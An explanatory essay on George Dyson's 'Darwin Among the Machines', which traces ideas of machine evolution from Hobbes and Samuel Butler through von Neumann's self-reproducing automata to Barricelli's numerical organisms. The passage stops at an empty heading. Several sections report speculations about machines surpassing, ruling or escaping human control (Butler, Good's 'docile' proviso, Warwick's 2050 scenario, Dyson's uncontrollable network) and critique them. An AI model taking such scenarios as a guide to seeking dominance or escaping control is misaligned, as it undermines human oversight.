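# George Dyson's Darwin Among the Machines: the argument that computer networks are evolving a collective intelligence

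## What does the book argue?

*Darwin Among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence* (1997), by the American historian of technology George Dyson, traces ideas about thinking machines from the seventeenth century to the World Wide Web. Dyson argues that evolution produces intelligence, which belongs to groups of parts and never to a single part. He also argues that computers and the people who use them are growing into a new collective mind that nobody designed. He took the title from a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

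Dyson is a kayak builder and self-taught historian, the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson and the mathematician Verena Huber-Dyson. He grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, where the mathematician John von Neumann built one of the first electronic computers. Pieces of early machines rusted in nearby barns, according to Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997), a review with an interview. At sixteen he left to live in a tree house and work on boats. He researched the book in a small university library in Bellingham, Washington, according to Mateosian's *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), a review in the engineering magazine IEEE Micro.

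The main text is 228 pages long. Most of its twelve chapters take their titles from older works, including Thomas Hobbes's "Leviathan", Alan Turing's "On Computable Numbers" and the novelist Olaf Stapledon's "Last and First Men". The seventh chapter, "Symbiogenesis", covers the mathematician Nils Barricelli, who bred self-copying numbers in von Neumann's computer, and the eighth covers the engineer Paul Baran and the design of networks.

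When Dyson was writing, the web was very young and most people had never used it. It grew about fiftyfold in twenty months, from 18,957 sites in August 1995 to a million in April 1997, according to figures from the research firm Netcraft reported in Internet News' *50 Million Web Sites Served, And Counting* (2004). The Internet as a whole had 19.5 million hosts, or connected computers, in July 1997, according to *Internet Survey Reaches 19.5 Million Internet Host Level* (1997).

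### Some biology first

Selection is the process by which variants that copy themselves more successfully become more common. It requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some individuals leave more offspring than others, but not that anyone plan the result.

Dyson stresses the difference between replication and reproduction. Replication makes an exact copy, as of a DNA sequence or a computer file, while reproduction makes a similar but not identical individual, as when a dog has puppies. Genes replicate and organisms reproduce, according to Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, The Origins of [Artificial] Life*, an excerpt from the book that he published on the website Edge. Selection can work with either, because offspring need only roughly resemble their parents.

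Symbiogenesis is the theory that complex organisms arise when simpler ones join in lasting partnerships. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky named it in 1909. Biologists outside Russia mostly ignored or dismissed it until the American biologist Lynn Margulis restored its standing. Her best evidence came from mitochondria, the structures that supply animal and plant cells with energy. Their molecules resemble those of bacteria more closely than those of the cells around them.

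Dyson explains the appeal of the theory with the example of a book. It is far more likely to come from combining words and sentences than from shuffling letters, because using parts that already work saves a great deal of trial and error. A thirty-letter sentence is one of about 10^42 possible strings. If it consists of six words from a dictionary of 10,000, it is one of 10^24 possible combinations, which reduces the search by a factor of about 10^18.

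### The argument in six steps

Dyson nowhere sets his argument out as a list. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. All intelligence is collective.
2. Evolution solves problems, and is itself a kind of intelligence.
3. Copied code varies, undergoes selection and combines into larger wholes.
4. Networks give this code a worldwide habitat.
5. People and machines together form one composite organism.
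6. The parts of that organism, people included, could neither understand nor direct it.

Dyson supports some of these claims much better than others. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, called the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history". He complained that the thesis appears in brief reflections at the ends of chapters, with little connection to the evidence before them. That is slightly unfair to the third step, the evolution of code, for which Dyson offers a biological hypothesis, an experiment and a series of figures. He supports the first two steps with examples and a definition. The fourth is mostly plain history. He asserts the composite organism more than he argues for it, and he only suggests the last step.

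Dyson writes that "all intelligence is collective." No neuron in a brain understands anything, and he extends the point to the molecules of a cell and to microprocessors. Suber lists further cases from the book: teams of human calculators, free markets and many-celled animals. If all these cases are accepted, it follows that whatever is intelligent has many parts. To say anything about the Internet, Dyson needs something closer to the converse, that whatever has many parts is intelligent. That does not follow, since a sand dune also has many parts. The parts have to be organised, and Dyson argues that evolution organises them.

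Dyson's argument here depends largely on how he defines intelligence. "Efficient search is what intelligence is all about," he writes. A species tries out many combinations of genes in many bodies at once and keeps those that succeed, much as a computer with many processors explores a problem in parallel. By this definition, evolution is intelligent whether or not anything is aware of the search. Readers who think that intelligence requires understanding or purpose will reject the definition, and Dyson gives them little reason to reconsider beyond a warning, taken from Barricelli, against judging a whole by the stupidity of its parts.

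Dyson thinks nature makes minds by growing far too many neurons and then pruning them. He compares this to carving a canoe out of a tree, whereas engineers assemble a computer the way one assembles a kayak from a frame and a skin.

### Life that began twice

Dyson's account of how code evolves starts from his father's hypothesis about the origin of life. A living cell does two different jobs. Metabolism, carried out mostly by proteins, takes in energy and materials and keeps the cell's chemistry going. Replication copies the nucleic acids, DNA and RNA. In modern cells neither can go on without the other, so it is hard to see how either got started.

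In *Origins of Life*, a lecture he gave in Japan, Freeman Dyson (1984) proposed that life began twice. First came cell-like droplets whose molecules kept one another's reactions going, and which reproduced only approximately. Nucleic acids arrived later as parasites on this chemistry and gradually became indispensable to their host. He presented this as an extension of Margulis's picture back to the earliest cells.

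Two beginnings are more likely if they don't have to happen at the same time. Suppose that each has a one in a million chance of happening in any given year. If both must happen in the same year, the expected wait is a trillion years. If the first can happen and then persist until the second does, the wait is about two million years. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. The argument depends on the first beginning being able to persist, and Freeman Dyson built a mathematical model to show that a population of a few thousand molecular units could, with reasonable probability, pass from disorder to a self-sustaining order by chance fluctuation alone.

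Freeman Dyson presented the hypothesis cautiously. Chemists had made RNA with an enzyme but no template, and with a template but no enzyme, but never with neither. He thought any of the rival theories might be right, and said he preferred metabolism first "because it is unfashionable". The question is still open. Replication first remains the majority view but has serious difficulties, according to *Evolution from Composome to RNA Replicase*, a paper of January 2026. *Coevolution of reproducers and replicators at the origin of life* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest modern relative of the hypothesis. It models a partnership between dividing protocells without genomes and primitive genetic elements, and finds conditions under which the partnership survives, including that the partners' rates of copying stay coordinated.

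George Dyson applies the dual-origin hypothesis to computers. Hardware corresponds to metabolism because it draws power and keeps processes running. Software corresponds to replication because anyone can copy code exactly, but it does nothing until a machine runs it. People looking for artificial life should therefore expect to find metabolism and replication separately before they find a complete creature. In 1997 he saw "electronic metabolism" spreading everywhere, full of replicating code, "just as the dual-origin hypothesis predicts".

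"Predicts" is too strong a word for the link between Freeman Dyson's theory that life began twice and his son George's account of hardware and software. Freeman Dyson proposed two beginnings because unguided chemistry had to produce two improbable things, whereas engineers built hardware and software for each other. The order also differs. By George Dyson's own account, von Neumann and his colleagues worked out the machine's instructions on paper before the machine existed, while in Freeman Dyson's theory metabolism came long before replication. The two cases are alike in that code needs a host, as a gene needs a cell. George Dyson uses this similarity to answer the objection that people design software, saying that a program should be compared to a strand of DNA and not to an organism.

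### From punched cards to the Internet

Dyson's history of code begins with order codes, the instructions for the elementary operations a given machine can carry out. Programmers kept the sequences that worked and reused them as subroutines for common tasks. Subroutines became part of programming languages and, by the 1960s, of operating systems, the programs that manage a computer and run its other programs. Dyson reads this as symbiogenesis, in which tested parts combine into new wholes.

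Software and computer memory grew rapidly. IBM shipped its model 650 computer in 1954 with 6,000 lines of code. The first release of its operating system OS/360, in 1966, had just under 400,000 instructions, and by the early 1970s it had 2 million. System software from the major manufacturers grew from a total of 1 million lines in 1959 to 100 million in 1972, doubling about every two years. The world's computers had a total of 1,000 megabytes of working memory in 1966, when it cost $4.00 a byte, and 10,000 megabytes five years later, when it cost $1.20 a byte. Dyson took these figures from a 1979 handbook by Montgomery Phister.

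The growth in the amount of code shows a habitat filling up, but it is not evidence of selection. OS/360 took five thousand programmer-years of paid work, and a firm that hires more programmers gets more lines of code whether or not anything evolves. To show selection, Dyson would need evidence of some code spreading at the expense of other code because of what it did. He gives cases of this but no counts. John Backus, the main author of the programming language Fortran, remarked that some programming systems succeeded because of the number of machines they would run on. The machines in turn depended on the successful languages, and machines tied to dying languages disappeared.

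A second stage began in the 1970s with the microprocessor. Code no longer depended on the next generation of mainframes to spread, because people passed it around on floppy disks, and software producers copied, combined and stole one another's work. Dyson's example is VisiCalc, the spreadsheet program that Dan Fylstra brought to market in 1979. Dyson observes that companies came and went "but successful code lived on".

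In the third stage, the Internet replaced the disks. Code could now travel at the speed of light and run in millions of places at once, which Dyson compares to every cell of a body carrying the same genes. He expected much from languages such as Java, whose programs run on many kinds of machine and so can combine across them. A year later, in *CODE*, a conversation on Edge (Brockman, Dyson and colleagues, 1998), he described Microsoft as a place that releases code and keeps whatever the market buys. He also called the analogy with organisms "highly tenuous", which his admirers tend to leave out.

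### The network, and the people in it

Packet switching, which sends data in small blocks routed through a network without central control, made this third stage possible. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND Corporation, proposed a network in which several hundred stations could still communicate after an enemy attack. The network would divide all traffic into standard blocks of about 1,024 bits, each carrying the addresses of sender and receiver and a counter that goes up by one at every station on the way.

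Stations use the counter to estimate the shortest routes. If blocks from San Francisco reach a station by one line with a count of four and by another with a count of nine, the first line is probably the shorter way back to San Francisco. Each station keeps a table of these counts, gives more weight to recent ones, and passes each block on at once, like a hot potato, by the best line that is not busy or destroyed. In Baran's simulation, 49 stations started with empty tables and were routing traffic efficiently within half a second of simulated time. In simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, about three times the minimum number of links was enough to keep nearly all the surviving stations in contact.

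Baran's network is a very clear example of the collective intelligence Dyson describes. Each station has information only about its neighbours, "yet the overall system adapts", as Baran put it. But Baran wrote the routing rule himself, and no variants competed or died out. His network therefore supports the claim that a group can solve problems beyond any member, but not the claim that such abilities evolve unplanned.

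Dyson argues that people and machines depend on each other and are forming a "complex collective organism composed of individual intelligences". The mutual dependence is easy to accept, but farmers and wheat also depend on each other, and few would call them one organism. The book does not really defend its use of the word. Dyson himself places the World Wide Web "somewhere between mechanism and organism", a line Margulis quoted in her Times Higher Education review, *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998).

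Dyson leaves open whether computer networks will develop a mind, and he thinks it presumptuous to assume that artificial intelligence will work on a level or time scale that people can follow. Cohen (1998), in a reader's review also titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, took him to mean that a conscious mind is inevitable. But in the passage Cohen quotes, Dyson writes of "what mind, if any" will come of it all, and says it is too early to expect a meaningful answer. In the *CODE* conversation, Dyson said he did not think anyone could stop the growth of many-celled forms of organisation on the Net, or necessarily should, but he gave no argument for this opinion.

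### A history book, with people in it

Dyson calls the book a history, though many readers have taken it for a prophecy and its sellers encouraged them. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a talk at Wake Forest University, Dyson (2000) recalled that the publishers wanted the subtitle "The Future of Global Intelligence". He refused, telling them, "You can't do any future, it's a history book." Schweitzer Online's description of the British edition, *Darwin Among the Machines*, promises "unseen creatures" that will soon outdo humans in speed, intelligence and longevity. John Brockman, the literary agent behind Edge, wrote in his introduction to the excerpt that Dyson sees the web as a "sentient being".

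Mateosian goes further and says that Dyson makes no predictions at all. This is not quite right, since Dyson states flatly in the excerpt that software objects "will form higher-level structures distributed across the net". But he leaves the larger questions open. In the introduction, he asks whether we will remain one species or become many, and whether we will keep our many minds or merge into one. He wrote those two questions after finishing the rest of the book, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly in *Many Species, One Mind*.

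Dyson's network includes its users, so it is a misreading to say he expects machines to wake up and leave humanity behind. He told Salon that the network "wouldn't function for a minute" without "all those people sitting at their desks". He compared their situation to that of single cells that joined into larger bodies and lost their freedom. But the danger he stressed at Wake Forest was that people would become less intelligent. He said that most human intelligence is learned and could wither quickly if life became too easy. He was already trying to save one piece of it, a tradition of kayak design that he told Salon was 10,000 years old and in danger of being lost.

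## Who argued before Dyson that machines evolve, and what did he change?

In 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler published the idea that machines evolve. Dyson starts two centuries earlier with the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who knew nothing of evolution but thought that reasoning, life and government were all fundamentally mechanical.

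### Hobbes and the artificial man

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), calls reason "nothing but reckoning", by which he means adding and subtracting the consequences of names. He repeats the claim in *De Corpore* (1655), with the example of someone who sees a thing far off. At first the observer knows only that it is a body. Closer up, he sees it move and adds "animated". Then he hears it speak and adds "rational", which brings the sum to "man". If the man walks away, the observer subtracts the same ideas in reverse order.

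Hobbes's theory is about how people think. It applies to machines only if anything that performs the right computation is reasoning, which Hobbes never claims. Dyson adds that claim himself. In *Retrospect — Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (2009), an article for the magazine Make, he writes of "the era of digital computation that Hobbes predicted". Hobbes made no such prediction, but he did remove an obstacle to the idea of reasoning machines, because reasoning that consists of operations on signs needs no special faculty of the soul. The philosopher John Haugeland had already called Hobbes the grandfather of artificial intelligence in 1985.

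Hobbes also means something narrower by artificial life than Dyson does. He defines life as a motion of limbs that begins from some part within, and asks why a watch, with a spring for a heart and wheels for joints, should not then have "an artificiall life". His point is that bodies are mechanisms. Dyson uses the phrase for code that grows, breeds and varies, none of which a watch does.

The Leviathan is the state, an artificial man whose parts are people. The sovereign is its soul, magistrates are its joints, counsellors are its memory, laws are its reason and will, and civil war is its death. This is a precedent for Dyson because Hobbes gives memory and reason to a body made of many people. But Hobbes was defending obedience to a single ruler just after the English Civil War, and he thought a multitude becomes one person only when someone represents it. By that standard the Internet, which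 has no representative, is still a multitude. People also make Hobbes's state deliberately, through covenants that he compares to God's words "let us make man".

Dyson leaves the ruler and the makers out of Hobbes's account of the state and adds machines. In the Make article, he says Hobbes expected the state to take its substance partly from "the ingenuity of its machines", and that *Leviathan* suggested an artificial intelligence ranking between humankind and God. Hobbes does not include machines among the parts he lists in his introduction.

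### Butler's letter of 1863

Other writers came close to Butler's idea before he did. In Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), the narrator calls machines that make machines the "mystery of mysteries". In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by asking readers to imagine boats that could breed. Owners would keep the best for each purpose, and the first boat would in time give rise to skiffs, sloops and scows. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, suggests that this was the first published comparison of biological evolution with that of technology. Gray used the comparison to explain how animals evolve, while Butler asked what it implied about machines.

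Butler had gone to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep. *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. He begins by arguing that machines have advanced quickly, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, while animals and plants have changed slowly. He proposes counting machines as a new kingdom of life, which has followed the animal kingdom as animals followed plants.

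Butler argues that human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people keep the designs that serve them and abandon the rest. He also finds signs of descent. Watches, he says, descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He sees the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, left over from when it kept the hot bowl off the table.

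Butler then asks what will succeed humankind, and his answer is machines. People keep giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and he argues that this ability will be to machines what intellect has been to people. He predicts that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Machines will look after people as farmers look after livestock, without cruelty, because they will need people to fuel them, repair them and above all breed them. Machines might one day take over even the breeding, since they already help to make other machines, but Butler thinks this is a long way off.

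Butler promises his readers a comfortable captivity, but then calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He argues that calling this impossible only proves that people are already slaves.

Butler's argument is weak where it moves from machines being useful to machines being supreme. Dog breeders also select for usefulness, and this makes dogs more obliging. Such selection would put machines in charge only if the most useful machines were also the hardest to do without or control. Butler's evidence is that more and more people spend their lives tending engines. That shows dependence, but people also spend their lives tending sheep, as Butler did for a time, without sheep ruling them. Dyson keeps Butler's claim that people depend on machines but drops his call for war against them.

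### Limbs, clover and *Erewhon*

After returning to England, Butler argued both sides. He expanded the letter into "The Mechanical Creation", which a London paper, *The Reasoner*, printed on 1 July 1865. Four weeks later *The Press* ran his "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), now in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In that essay he says that "a previous correspondent", meaning himself, was wrong to treat machines as creatures, and argues that they are limbs people add to their own bodies.

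Samuel Butler's essay "Lucubratio Ebria" treats tools as limbs that people can add without having to evolve them. The first ape to carry a stick gained a limb in this way. Umbrellas and spectacles are limbs too, a pocket-book holds its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. Because these limbs cost money, Butler considers the rich more highly organised than the poor, and the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He also argues that tools shape their users, who are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". Dyson's idea of a composite organism made of people and machines is closer to this essay than to the Butler letter whose title he borrowed.

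Butler reworked all this for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. In the novel, a professor of hypothetics had persuaded the country's people centuries earlier that machines would supplant them, and they had destroyed every machine in use for less than 271 years. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", give the professor's reasoning.

The best argument in these chapters is a reply to the objection that no machine copies itself. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. A complicated machine is more like "a city or society" than a single animal, and different machines breed its different parts. Dyson quotes from this passage in Make. It suits his argument because it treats a whole population of machines and helpers as able to reproduce even when no single member can.

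The professor is gloomier than Cellarius. He writes that machines, like parasites, have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", and that people will pay to make them breed better. Once machines make the weak as capable as the strong, the human body may become rudimentary. Dyson has the same worry about the mind, fearing that an easy life will wither human intelligence. Butler gave the theory that machines are extra human limbs to a second Erewhonian writer, who loses the argument.

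In about 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine full of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, a band between them tightened, so that afterwards one tended to turn the other. In this way the machine would learn by association. It might also make others like itself, with accidental differences, and those best at finding fuel would last longest. Because no human chose which machines survived, Marshall was describing natural selection, whereas Butler had described something closer to breeding. Marshall's paper was not published until 1994. George Eliot, in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), imagined unconscious machines replacing humanity. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she knew the science well enough to reach the idea by herself.

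### Was Butler joking?

Some reviewers took the machine chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in his *Preface to Second Edition*, where he professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin. He added that he was surprised nobody had named the book that "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" seemed most naturally aimed at. The editors of Darwin's correspondence identify it as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler, no relation, drew parallels between nature and the Bible to show that God made both. Samuel Butler had told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he was only showing how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition.

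By Butler's own account, the most famous argument for machine evolution is a parody of arguing by analogy. This is awkward for Dyson, who often argues by analogy and asks in his Edge excerpt whether Butler's "predictions" are coming true.

Still, Butler was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended, so he had reason to play the chapters down. Other evidence suggests that he was partly serious. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he traced his theory of heredity, which he still believed "quite sound", to his second article on machines, which treated them from a different point of view. In 1880 he recalled asking himself whether life might be only a very intricate mechanism, in which case machines might become intricate enough to live. He was most likely joking about the war on machines but serious in asking whether life was a mechanism.

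Dyson's claim that Butler foresaw the World Wide Web is weaker. Margulis's review in Times Higher Education quotes the evidence, a letter about the telegraph signed "Lunaticus". The writer looks forward to the day when a sheep farmer in a back-country hut can hear his wool sold in London and listen to an oratorio at Exeter Hall. Butler probably wrote the letter, but nobody has established this. It is a good forecast of cheap communication, but it does not describe a network that thinks.

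### Luck or cunning

Butler and Darwin at first admired each other. In December 1862 *The Press* printed a dialogue by Butler on the *Origin*, and Darwin liked it enough to send it to an English editor, praising its "clear and accurate" view of his theory. By the late 1870s Butler had decided that Darwin had left mind out of evolution and slighted earlier evolutionists, including Darwin's own grandfather Erasmus. Then in 1879 Darwin introduced a translated essay on Erasmus by the German writer Ernst Krause, without mentioning that Krause had revised it after Butler's latest book came out and had added an attack on Butler. Darwin never answered Butler's complaint in public, and Butler held a personal grudge for the rest of his life.

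Butler's *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887) is about where useful variations come from. In Darwin's theory, variations arise without regard to what a creature needs, and selection keeps the ones that happen to help. Butler called this luck. He believed instead in cunning, by which he meant that living things feel needs, find ways to meet them and pass the resulting habits to their offspring as a kind of unconscious memory. A species would then accumulate skill much as a person does.

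Margulis sides with Butler and describes Darwin's theory as change by chance alone. This is unfair to Darwin, because selection does not work by chance. Butler's alternative has fared badly because, with limited exceptions, offspring do not inherit what their parents learned unless somebody teaches them.

Dyson keeps Butler's conclusion but replaces the mechanism. He values Butler's claim of what Dyson calls "species-level intelligence", which needs neither a blind watchmaker nor an all-knowing God. He also likes Butler's complaint that people call a thing intelligent only when they can understand it. But the search that Dyson calls intelligence does not require any creature to want anything, so it is Darwin's selection under a more flattering name. Butler would probably have thought he had lost the argument.

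Butler's theory fits machines better than animals, although the cunning belongs to the engineers. They learn from a machine in use and build the lesson into the next model, so technology passes on acquired improvements. Dyson writes of "Lamarckian tendencies among machines", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals inherit what their parents acquire.

### What von Neumann added

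Butler never explained how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. It seems the parent would have to contain the whole plan of its offspring and the means of carrying it out, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last. John von Neumann solved this problem in lectures and manuscripts that Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

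His automaton has three working parts and a coded description:

- A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives.
- A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, runs A and then B, puts the new description into the new machine and releases it.

Let d(X) be the description of a machine X. When A + B + C receives its own description, d(A + B + C), the constructor builds another A + B + C, the copier makes another d(A + B + C), and the controller joins them. The result is a complete copy of the first automaton, including its description. Because the automaton uses the description both as instructions to execute and as an object to copy, the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

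The scheme also allows evolution. Suppose the description includes a further device, F. If an accident alters the part that describes F, the offspring will have a different device and pass it on. An accident in the part that describes A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists worked out that cells use it in the same two ways.

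Von Neumann's automaton gives an exact sense to Dyson's distinction between replication and reproduction, since it replicates its description and reproduces its body. But unlike most software, the automaton carries its own constructor. Dyson answers that DNA depends on a host too, but DNA helps to specify the cell that reads it, while a spreadsheet program does not specify a chip factory. For computers to reproduce themselves in von Neumann's sense, the system has to include the factories and the people who run them. This may be the best reason for Dyson to include people in his organism, and it is a better one than he gives.

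Dyson takes a second idea, about complexity, from von Neumann, who observed that a triangle is easy to define but the ability to see one thing as like another is very hard to define. Von Neumann suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might itself be the simplest description of that ability. Dyson extends this to complex networks in general, and uses it to support his view that the members of a collective mind could not understand that mind. He later made the idea a "third law" of artificial intelligence. Von Neumann offered only a conjecture, and even if it is true, it rules out only a complete description shorter than the thing described. Partial descriptions can still be useful, as they are in weather forecasting.

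The idea of coalitions comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which von Neumann wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. With three players, two can gain by cooperating against the third. In one of the book's simplest games, each of three players secretly names one of the others, and if two name each other, the third pays them half a unit each. A player can win only by being in a pair, and the rules do not determine which pair will form.

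Dyson pictures life as playing such a game against nature and winning through coalitions of molecules, cells, species and even ideas. This goes well beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, in which players know the rules and bargain. Molecules do neither, although biologists showed in the 1970s that selection can take the place of calculation. The partners in a coalition also remain separate players who divide the winnings, so game theory can explain why an alga and a fungus might cooperate but not, by itself, why they become a lichen.

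### Good, Kelly and Warwick

By 1997 several writers had described how machines might surpass people. One was the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

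Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) is much closer to Dyson. Kelly describes beehives, economies and computer networks as systems without a centre, which adapt well but are hard to predict or steer because nobody directs them. In one of his examples, about five thousand people at a Las Vegas conference played the video game Pong. Each half of the audience controlled one paddle by holding up red or green wands, and the paddle followed the average. They played quite well without a leader.

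Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines* in the same year as Dyson's book. He argued that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, and that robots more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. He imagined a world in 2050 where machines rule and use people as labour.

| | What becomes intelligent | Where improvement comes from | Place of people |
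|---|---|---|---|
| Good | One machine | Its designers, then the machine itself | Inventors who need to keep it docile |
| Kelly | Systems without a centre | Evolution that builders set going | Builders who give up control |
| Warwick | Robots | Engineers, then the robots | A subject species |
| Dyson | A network of machines and users | Selection and combination among pieces of code | Parts of the network |

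Good's proviso that the machine be docile makes no sense in Dyson's picture, because there is no single machine. There is also no robot race for humans to fight, as there is in Warwick's. The lack of a designer separates Dyson from the others less clearly than he suggests, since engineers designed nearly every part of the network and only the whole grew without a plan. Kelly says much the same about the whole, but unlike Dyson, he writes partly to teach engineers how to build things they will not fully control.

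Dyson's larger departure is in his treatment of people, which is less comforting than the word "symbiosis" suggests. Butler's machines would at least have kept people as a farmer keeps horses. In *CODE*, his conversation with John Brockman, Dyson looked at the Internet from the point of view of the code, from which a user at a terminal is either "a synapse to some other coded process" or a means to some formally definable end.

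## What did Barricelli's experiments show?

The nearest thing to direct evidence in Dyson's book is the work of Nils Barricelli (1912–1993), an Italian-Norwegian mathematician who came to the Institute for Advanced Study in the spring of 1953. He put random numbers into the memory of the Institute's computer, set rules by which they copied themselves, and watched what they formed.

Barricelli wanted to test theories of evolution. He argued that experiments with numbers let the experimenter set all the causes, whereas with viruses or bacteria it is hard to exclude other causes of adaptation, such as the inheritance of acquired characters. He published his first report in 1954 in the Italian journal *Methodos*. *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"* (Taylor and Bianchi, 2026), which accompanies their English translation, describes the report as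 probably the first publication on experiments in artificial life.

### Numbers that need neighbours

The Institute's machine stored 40,960 bits, about five kilobytes, on forty cathode-ray tubes. It had no operating system or programming language, so Barricelli wrote his instructions in binary. His universe was a ring of 512 cells, each either empty or holding an 8-bit number. The ring took up a tenth of the memory. He seeded it with numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of playing cards. His rules, which he called norms, determined how numbers moved and copied themselves, and what happened when two landed in the same cell.

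Barricelli's *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962) begins with a simpler design that fails to produce evolution. Each number n stays in place, and a copy of it appears n cells away. The numbers multiply and mutate, and the fitter ones survive, but mutation only turns one number into another. Barricelli concluded that evolution needs something besides mutation and selection, and he took it from the theory of symbiogenesis, in which separate replicators combine. A single gene with two possible forms has only two variants for selection to act on, while twenty such genes together have 2^20, or about a million, combinations.

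He therefore changed the norm so that a number could multiply only with the help of a different number:

- A number n moves n cells to the right in the next generation, or to the left if n is negative.
- If its new cell previously held a different number m, a second copy of n goes m cells from n's old position. If that cell also held a different number, the rule applies again.
- If two different numbers land in the same cell, it stays empty. If two identical numbers land there, one remains.

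A 1 by itself moves one cell to the right in every generation and never multiplies. Two 1s side by side do no better, because the neighbour would only send the second copy to the same cell as the first. But suppose that cell 4 holds 1 and cell 5 holds −1. The 1 moves to cell 5, which held −1, so a second 1 goes one cell to the left of cell 4, into cell 3. The −1 moves to cell 4, which held 1, so a second −1 goes into cell 6. There are now two pairs. Dots mark empty cells:

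| Generation | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | · | · | · | 1 | −1 | · | · | · |
| 1 | · | · | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | · | · |
| 2 | · | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | · |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In generation 2 the four numbers make eight copies, but two 1s land together in cell 4 and two −1s in cell 5, so six numbers remain. After that, the colony gains one pair per generation.

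The pair never changes, because this norm includes no mutation. Barricelli's mutation norm A puts a new number in some of the cells where different numbers collide. If the cell was empty in the previous generation, the size of the new number is the distance between the nearest numbers on either side of the cell in that generation. The new number is positive if those two numbers had the same sign and negative if they did not. If the cell was occupied in the previous generation, it is left empty, as it would be without mutation.

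Suppose cell 1 holds 2, cell 4 holds −1, and the cells between them are empty. Both numbers land in cell 3. The nearest numbers on either side are three cells apart and have opposite signs, so cell 3 becomes −3. In one of Barricelli's runs, a stray −3 entered a colony of the pair (1, −1) and turned it into a colony of (1, −3).

Barricelli wrote the numbers' dependence on one another into the norm, so cooperation was a premise of his experiments, not a result. He could discover only what followed from that dependence.

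### Repair, crossing and parasites

Starting from the numbers 5, 1 and −3, and with no mutation, the ring organised itself within a few generations into the repeating pattern (5, −3, 1, −3, 0, −3, 1, 0), where 0 is an empty cell. Barricelli called such a group, whose members can reproduce only together, a numerical symbioorganism. In another run, he filled a row of 80 cells with 1s, −1s and gaps by tossing two coins. Several different symbioorganisms formed within 100 generations, so their appearance was not a rare accident.

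Barricelli's numerical organisms could repair damage. He deleted a large, random share of the numbers from each of about five neighbouring organisms of the same kind. Together they restored the original pattern in a few generations, though none could have done so alone. Repair was more likely to succeed when a larger number of damaged neighbours took part, and it sometimes left a gene missing.

They could also cross, producing offspring with genes from both parents. When (9, −11, 1, −7) met (5, −11, 1, −3) on its right, the offspring was (5, −11, 1, −7). When the parents' positions were swapped, it was (9, −11, 1, −3). Crossing these two offspring gave back the original parents. None of Barricelli's norms provides for sex or inheritance from two parents, so this is perhaps his most surprising result.

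Parasites were common. The pattern (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 0) lost its numbers one by one when alone, but next to the pair (1, −1) it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed the pair. Many runs ended when a parasite destroyed its host and then died out.

Barricelli drew these conclusions by inspecting printed patterns. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, point out that he lacked the resources to test the conclusions rigorously. They rebuilt his system and outline an experiment to measure how well the organisms withstand intruding numbers. Taylor (2026), in *Barricelli translation and commentary submitted*, reports rewriting the 1954 simulation to reproduce its figures. The patterns are easy to check because the norms are so simple, but no one has yet measured how reliably the organisms repair themselves.

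### Five thousand generations

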